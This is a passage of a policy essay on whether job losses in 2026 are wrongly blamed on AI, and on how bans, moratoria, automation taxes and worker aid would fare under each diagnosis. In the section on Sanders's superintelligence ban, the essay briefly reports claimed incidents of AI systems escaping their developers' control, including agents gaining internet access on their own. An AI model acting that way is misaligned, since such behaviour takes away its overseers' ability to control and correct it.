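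The range of 10% to 20% matches a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to that level within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but his forecast runs until 2030 and could still come true. The forecast also makes Anthropic's products sound powerful, whereas Sam Altman's remark about companies using AI as cover for layoffs moves blame away from OpenAI's products.

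Federal Reserve officials were more cautious. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said at a press conference in September 2025 that AI was probably having some effect on the hiring of young graduates but was not the main cause, and that the economy and job creation had slowed more generally. He called his view partly a guess. His view was close to what the payroll data suggested at the time, though the gap for young workers has widened since. Powell largely avoided blaming AI, even though doing so would have been convenient for the Fed, whose own interest-rate rises are a leading explanation for the weak hiring of 2022 and 2023.

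In one of Blue Rose's surveys, 26% of voters trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 67% did not. A politician who correctly says that AI has caused only a small share of job losses so far might therefore struggle to persuade people, particularly since the claim sounds like a promise about future job losses.

### How parties in 33 countries talk about AI and work

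Chueri and Törnberg examined a much larger set of political speeches, about 1.5 million from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used software to find the speeches about AI and work, then used a language model to classify each one by whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to workers or an opportunity, and by what the speaker wanted done. They validated the model's coding.

| Response | What it includes | Share of all responses mentioned |
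|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Help for firms adopting AI, infrastructure, innovation | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, a say for workers, bans, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining and education | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours | 2.3% |

Speakers mentioned restricting AI almost ten times as often as compensating people for its effects. Earlier research on automation had led political scientists to expect that politicians would argue mainly over how to help the people who lost out. Compensation depends less than any other response on correctly identifying the cause of job losses.

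Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity. The radical left presented it as a threat and wanted restrictions. Green parties leaned towards seeing it as a threat but were split on what to do. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

Radical-right parties sided with the mainstream right. This is surprising because, in Western Europe, they gained votes in regions that installed more robots. Many of their voters have been harmed by machines or may be, yet the parties don't campaign against the machines. Chueri and Törnberg had suggested that such parties would rather fit insecurity about AI into their usual themes of national decline, immigration and betrayal by elites. If so, some of their voters will hear their job losses explained without any mention of technology, and will overlook AI even where it is the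 cause.

Parties in government were also more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, after allowing for the type of party, the country and the year. In these parliaments, there is little sign of ministers routinely blaming machines for a weak economy. A government facing high unemployment could blame AI, as Roosevelt partly blamed machines in the 1930s, but governments may avoid this because they are also trying to attract investment in AI.

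The study is limited as evidence about blame. It can count a speech as presenting AI as a threat because the speech mentions surveillance at work or the loss of skills, even if it makes no claim about unemployment. Politicians also rarely discussed AI and work, and speeches about it made up less than 1% of the total even in 2026.

### The argument over Blue Rose's polling

The most heated dispute in the United States has been over how Democrats should talk about AI. Blue Rose Research, the Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters but had risen more than any other in a year. It had passed guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. Blue Rose recommended bold economic promises and reported that AI videos with this kind of message raised support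 for Democrats more than videos on other topics.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) attacked this work in *Polling as Propaganda*. It accused Blue Rose, one of the Democrats' pollsters, of combining grievances about inflation and stagnant wages with separate grievances about AI to create the appearance of a crisis caused by AI, in effect encouraging voters to blame the wrong thing.

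Some of the criticism is fair. One question asked whether the government should prioritise helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or encouraging innovation, even if companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, and 22% were not sure. Both options assume that AI will destroy jobs, so "not sure" was the only choice for a respondent who expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. The result shows that people sympathise with laid-off workers, but it is weak evidence of whether they blame AI for current layoffs.

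ITIF is less convincing when it accuses Blue Rose of planting the idea of a "rigged" economy and then reporting agreement with it as a discovery. Respondents could also choose the opposite view, that things are mostly fair for people who work hard, and 26% did, while 64% chose "rigged". The language about AI stacking the deck comes from Blue Rose's summary of its findings, not from that question.

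Both sides chose their figures selectively. ITIF complains that Blue Rose emphasized the 69% who thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful and buried a nearly even split on AI's future development, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. But both figures are on the same slide, which also shows a result ITIF leaves out, that only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 39% were pessimistic.

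The sample advertisement is the hardest part to defend. It opens by claiming that "AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, well beyond even Sanders's figure of about three fifths over ten years. ITIF says no credible research supports the advertisement's claim. Blue Rose tested such videos by how far they moved people towards Democrats, so a false claim could score as well as a true one.

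The script blames corporations and billionaires more than the software, accusing them of planning to "fire everyone" and keep the profits. It also promises a guaranteed new job, protection for incomes up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing. These promises might have moved viewers whatever they believed about the cause of job losses, so the test cannot show how much the blame contributed. It also does not show how long the effect lasted. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, politicians' statements about AI no longer affected opinions after about two months.

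## Proposals to halt, tax or restrict AI, and what they do if the diagnosis is wrong

Americans who blame AI for lost jobs can already support several measures to slow it, tax it or limit its use. These measures also have other aims, and for some, jobs are a minor concern. The harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on what each measure would do in a town that lost its jobs for another reason.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

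In the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures, while *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47. By either count, the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

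*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres altogether, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of land for a project that had reportedly already collapsed. Support for restrictions averaged 81% where the question was simply whether people wanted data centres, but only 51% where the measure set a procedure and did not mention data centres.

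Job loss was not the main motive. Lundry cites a pre-election survey in which 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, ahead of harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). OpenAI paid for that survey and has an interest in voters worrying about bills rather than AI. But Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports similar answers from opponents who gave reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI, which may include jobs. Supporters mentioned jobs far more often, and 55% said a data centre would create them.

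*Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Sanders nonetheless planned to cite the midterms as a sign of discontent with AI and its possible effect on jobs. The votes are weak evidence of discontent over AI's effect on jobs.

A local ban also does almost nothing to prevent layoffs. If Piqua refuses a data centre, a company in Piqua can still replace its invoicing clerks with software that runs on computers in another state.

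Some of the candidates who won in November want to go further. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called for a halt to new data centres until the state legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, elected to the US Senate, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for them.

### A national moratorium

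Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop all building and upgrading of data centres that develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have very high-power or liquid-cooled servers. Existing data centres could keep running as they are.

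The halt would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. The government would have to approve AI products before their release. New data centres could not raise household electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and local communities could refuse them. Congress would also have to adopt policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the wealth it creates.

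Job loss is one motive for this bill. Six of the ten warnings in its opening section concern jobs, including Dario Amodei's prediction about entry-level office work and the Ford chief executive's prediction that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. All six are forecasts or plans, so the bill does not depend on blaming AI for layoffs that have already happened. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that in April Sanders appeared with the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the car workers' union and two teachers' unions to warn that AI could replace both blue-collar and white-collar workers.

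The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) quotes a J.P. Morgan strategist who wrote that efforts to slow construction before the election had either been temporary or struggled to advance.

### Sanders's proposed ban

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency while promoting a bill that he and Representative Greg Casar had announced in September. His statement changed no law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

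Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out two main measures. The first is a permanent ban on developing or using "artificial superintelligence", defined as any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or is able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the government. The second is a pause on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has set safety rules. People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

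The main argument for the ban is safety. The September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents gained internet access on their own. It does not mention jobs. In December, Sanders did warn of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", but as one of several dangers. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that his ultimate concern was the future of humanity.

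The case for the ban therefore depends little on whether AI caused the layoffs. People who support it because they fear losing control of AI have the same reason to do so whatever caused the weak hiring since 2022. The ban probably wouldn't bring back jobs, because it is aimed at more powerful systems and companies could keep most of the tools they already use. If regulators decided that an existing system already matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks, however, its users would lose it.

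The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers and he is due to lead the committee responsible for labour. It would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### Taxes on automation

A tax on automation would make replacing workers with machines or software more expensive. Governments have mostly avoided one. The European Parliament rejected the idea in 2017, and what newspapers called South Korea's "robot tax" that year only reduced a tax break for companies that bought automated equipment. Sanders's October 2025 report recommended a tax on large corporations, and the sponsor of New York's disclosure bill dropped a tax that an earlier version had included.

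*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes an economic case for such a tax. In its model, workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces a worker, other firms in the industry lose some of that worker's spending. The firm keeps all the wage savings but bears only part of the lost sales, so it replaces more workers than would be best even for the firms' owners as a group.

With their illustrative ratios and a wage of $50,000, AI does the job for $15,000 and saves the firm $35,000. The laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits and used to spend half of each dollar in the industry, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales (half of the missing $35,000). If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that cut the job loses only $1,750 of those sales.

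Suppose the cost of adapting AI to a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $70,000 for the hardest. Each firm automates 47.5% of its jobs, stopping when the next job would cost $33,250 to adapt, which is its saving minus its own lost sales. If the ten firms chose one rate together, they would count the whole $17,500 in lost sales and stop at 25%. A tax of $15,750 per automated job, equal to the sales that the other nine firms lose, would lead each firm to stop at 25% on its own.

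Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that other policies cannot remove firms' incentive to automate. A universal basic income raises living standards but does not change what a firm saves by automating the next job. A tax on capital income reduces profits without changing which choice is most profitable. A voluntary agreement would break down because every firm would gain by cheating.

The case for the tax depends on how much income laid-off workers recover. If they recovered 90% instead of 30%, the industry would lose only $2,500 in sales per job, and the right tax would fall to $2,250. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls. It is therefore most accurate when people replaced by machines stay out of work for a long time and the government doesn't make up for their lost spending. The signers of the Triple Revolution memorandum expected this in 1964.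 Employment did not turn out that way in the late 1960s, though AI may be different.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite layoffs that employers blamed on AI, including those at Block, as evidence that firms are racing to automate. If some of those employers were AI washing, that weakens the evidence that the race has begun but does not affect the model's logic.

### California's limits on firing by AI

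California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person check the decision against other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. It must also tell the worker that it used the system. A violation can bring a $500 penalty, and the rules apply from July 2027.

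California's unions sponsored the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier version as too broad in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed this version on 30 September 2026, together with the disclosure law SB 951.

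The motive for the No Robo Bosses Act is fairness. The sponsor's press release, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026), mentions people whom software had fired by mistake. An employer can still replace a whole department with AI as long as a person makes the decision. If software chose which 100 of 500 clerks to dismiss, the act could require someone to check the choices, but the employer could still dismiss 100. The act may well be worthwhile, but it is not a remedy for job losses caused by AI.

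### One town, two causes

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances cuts 1,000 office jobs in one town. Each paid $50,000, so the town loses $50 million a year in wages. In one case, sales have fallen. The company cut 700 of the jobs because high interest rates discouraged people from buying houses and the appliances to go in them, and the other 300 because tariffs on parts pushed up prices. In the other case, sales are steady, but AI now handles the orders, invoices and customer service.

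The table shows how many of these jobs each measure could save or bring back at the company, and its other main effects.

| Measure | If sales fell | If AI did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Local data-centre ban | None | None, as the software runs elsewhere |
| National moratorium | None, and less construction work | None, but it may slow later losses |
| Superintelligence ban and pause | None | Probably none, but it may prevent later losses |
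| Automation tax | None | About 470 if the tax came first, probably none if it came later |
| Human check on firing | None | None |
| Lower interest rates | Up to 700 | None, but other employers may hire |
| Public spending | Up to 1,000 | None, but other employers may hire |
| Tariff repeal | Up to 300 | None |
| Retraining | None, but it helps if other employers are hiring | The same |
| Wage insurance | None, but it tops up pay in a worse job | The same |

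The figure of 470 for the automation tax comes from the previous example, where the tax reduces automation from 47.5% of jobs to 25%. At that ratio, a company that would have cut 1,000 jobs cuts about 530, which saves about 470. If the tax takes effect after the company has paid to adapt the software, AI costs $15,000 a job plus $15,750 in tax, or $30,750. That is still far below a $50,000 wage, so the company has no reason to rehire anyone. An automation tax therefore works mainly by preventing job losses, and one passed after the jobs have gone may only raise revenue.

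**Measures that help only if the diagnosis is right.** Repealing the tariff can bring jobs back only in the first version, and an automation tax can save them only in the second. Even with the right diagnosis, "up to 300" may be optimistic. The tariffs of 2018–19 did not revive factory towns that had lost jobs to imports years earlier, and repealing a tariff could similarly come too late if the company has already closed its offices.

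The case for lower interest rates and more public spending depends less on whether AI caused the job losses. These policies cannot restore clerical work that software now does, but if the economy has room to grow, they can help other employers hire the clerks, much as many workers found new jobs after the 1964 tax cut.

Wage insurance helps laid-off workers whether a slump or a computer ended their old job. It pays part of the difference when they take a worse-paid job. The American version, which served workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to trade, paid half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. A clerk who went from $50,000 to $36,000 would have received $7,000 in the first year and $3,000 in the second. Wage insurance does nothing for people who cannot find any job, so they also need unemployment pay.

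Retraining would also help in both versions if there are vacancies, and probably more in the second, because the old jobs are not coming back. In a deep slump it mostly changes who gets the few jobs available, as Kennedy's economists argued. Sanders's proposal, which Gioino also describes, would pay Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. The laid-off workers would receive this in either version, but it would total $1 million, compared with $50 million in lost wages.

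Some measures do harm when the diagnosis is wrong, and a national moratorium is the clearest example. If the town's problem is weak spending, halting construction reduces spending further. If a company had been about to hire 500 people to build a data centre nearby, the town would have 1,500 people looking for work instead of 1,000. A badly designed automation tax could also do harm in a slump by raising costs for companies that need new software to survive. Marlin Steel, for instance, added staff after it bought modern machines.

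Blaming weak demand for job losses that AI caused can do as much harm. If AI had taken the jobs while the rest of the economy ran at full capacity, lower interest rates and more public spending would mostly raise prices. That risk is real in late 2026, when unemployment is low and inflation has led the Federal Reserve to raise rates. A government that blamed weak demand alone might also neglect retraining, as Killingsworth thought American governments did after 1964.

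The case for local data-centre bans and human review of firing decisions hardly depends on whether AI caused the job losses, because neither measure would change the number of layoffs. Voters and legislators can judge them by their effects on electricity bills, water and fairness.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance: aid that required proof of a cause

The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme offered retraining, longer unemployment pay and wage insurance, but only to people who had lost their jobs because of trade. It began in 1962 to compensate workers harmed by lower tariffs. A group of laid-off workers, their union or their employer petitioned the government, which investigated why the jobs had gone.

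The first version required workers to show that tariff cuts were the major reason for the rise in imports and that those imports were the major cause of their layoffs. The government approved no group of workers until 1969. Congress relaxed the test in 1974, requiring only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs.

Under the looser test, the Labor Department approved hundreds of thousands of workers in 1980, many of them from the car industry. That same year, the International Trade Commission, the federal body that investigates harm from imports, refused the industry protection because the recession had hurt it more than imports had. The two agencies were considering car jobs lost for the same mixture of reasons, but they applied different legal tests.

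The programme's definitions excluded other workers. In the early 2000s, the Labor Department denied aid to programmers whose work had moved to countries such as India, because it did not count software as an "article" that American firms produced. After workers sued, it changed its policy in 2006. Congress extended the programme to service workers in 2009, but later laws removed and restored their eligibility, which ended again in 2021.

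Some investigators approved petitions much more readily than others, so similar workers could receive help or miss out depending on who judged the cause of their layoffs. The economist Benjamin Hyman used these differences to measure the programme's effect. He found in 2018 that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, which is good evidence that the help benefited them. A later study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that people eligible for the wage insurance returned to work sooner and earned more in total.

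The programme approved roughly 100,000 workers a year near the end, far fewer than lost jobs for all reasons in a typical month.

Congress let the programme lapse on 1 July 2022, partly because the parties could not agree on which other trade measures to pass with it. People already approved could continue, but the Labor Department could no longer investigate or approve new petitions. A programme for one group of unemployed people has fewer supporters than one for all of them, and Congress also had to renew this one periodically.

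An AI version would face the same problems. In 2019, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan proposed extending the programme to workers who had lost jobs to automation. Investigators would have to decide whether AI caused a layoff, using records that mostly belong to the employer. If they had relied on New York's layoff notices, they would have approved no workers from the first 162 employers to file.

Under a test like that of 1962, officials could refuse help to all 75 furniture workers whose jobs both the slump and the software would have ended, because neither cause was clearly the major one. Under the 1974 wording, they could approve all 75. If help depended only on having lost a job, officials would not have to decide what caused the loss.

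### If AI's effect grows

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a law passed in 2026 because of a wrong diagnosis might still be useful by 2030. AI may have caused only a small share of job losses so far, but its effect could grow quickly, and Congress usually acts slowly.

There is evidence for the premise. The gap in employment between young workers in jobs exposed to AI and other young workers has widened each year. Cameron reports that Goldman Sachs's economists expect AI to displace more workers after 2027, and think its full effect might not show until a recession. In past recessions, employment in routine occupations fell sharply, especially after productivity booms, and did not recover. A company might cut clerks because sales fell and then find, when sales return, that software can do their work. Someone who had blamed only the slump would wrongly expect the company to rehire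 them.

The automation tax best supports this reply, because it saves the most jobs if it takes effect before the software arrives. Restrictions might also slow AI enough to give workers time to adjust. Cameron cites an analysis by Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public scepticism keep the effects on the job market manageable in one scenario, and AI displaces workers on a wide scale in another.

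But this argument rests on a forecast, so lawmakers can make it without claiming that AI caused past layoffs. Treating the danger as a future one would also lead them to write a better law. Congress could pass an automation tax that takes effect only when, say, payroll data show exposed workers of all ages losing ground for two years. The data would not settle the cause, but the tax would not burden firms during an ordinary slump. A moratorium that starts on the day it becomes law lacks that protection. And the possibility that AI will take jobs in 2030 does not help the 1,000 people in the first version of the example, who need customers to start buying appliances again.

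A law based on a wrong explanation of job losses is also hard to evaluate. If Congress halted data centres to save jobs, and hiring then recovered because interest rates fell, voters might credit the halt. If hiring stayed weak, its supporters could call for a stricter one. As with the tariffs of 2018–19, politicians may have little reason to correct the mistake.

The reply works better for measures that help workers whatever the cause of their job loss. The training act of 1962 helped people even though it was based partly on an exaggerated fear of automation, and wage insurance for anyone who loses a job could do the same. The insurance would mostly help people who lost work in ordinary slumps if AI's effect stays small, and would already be running if the effect grows.
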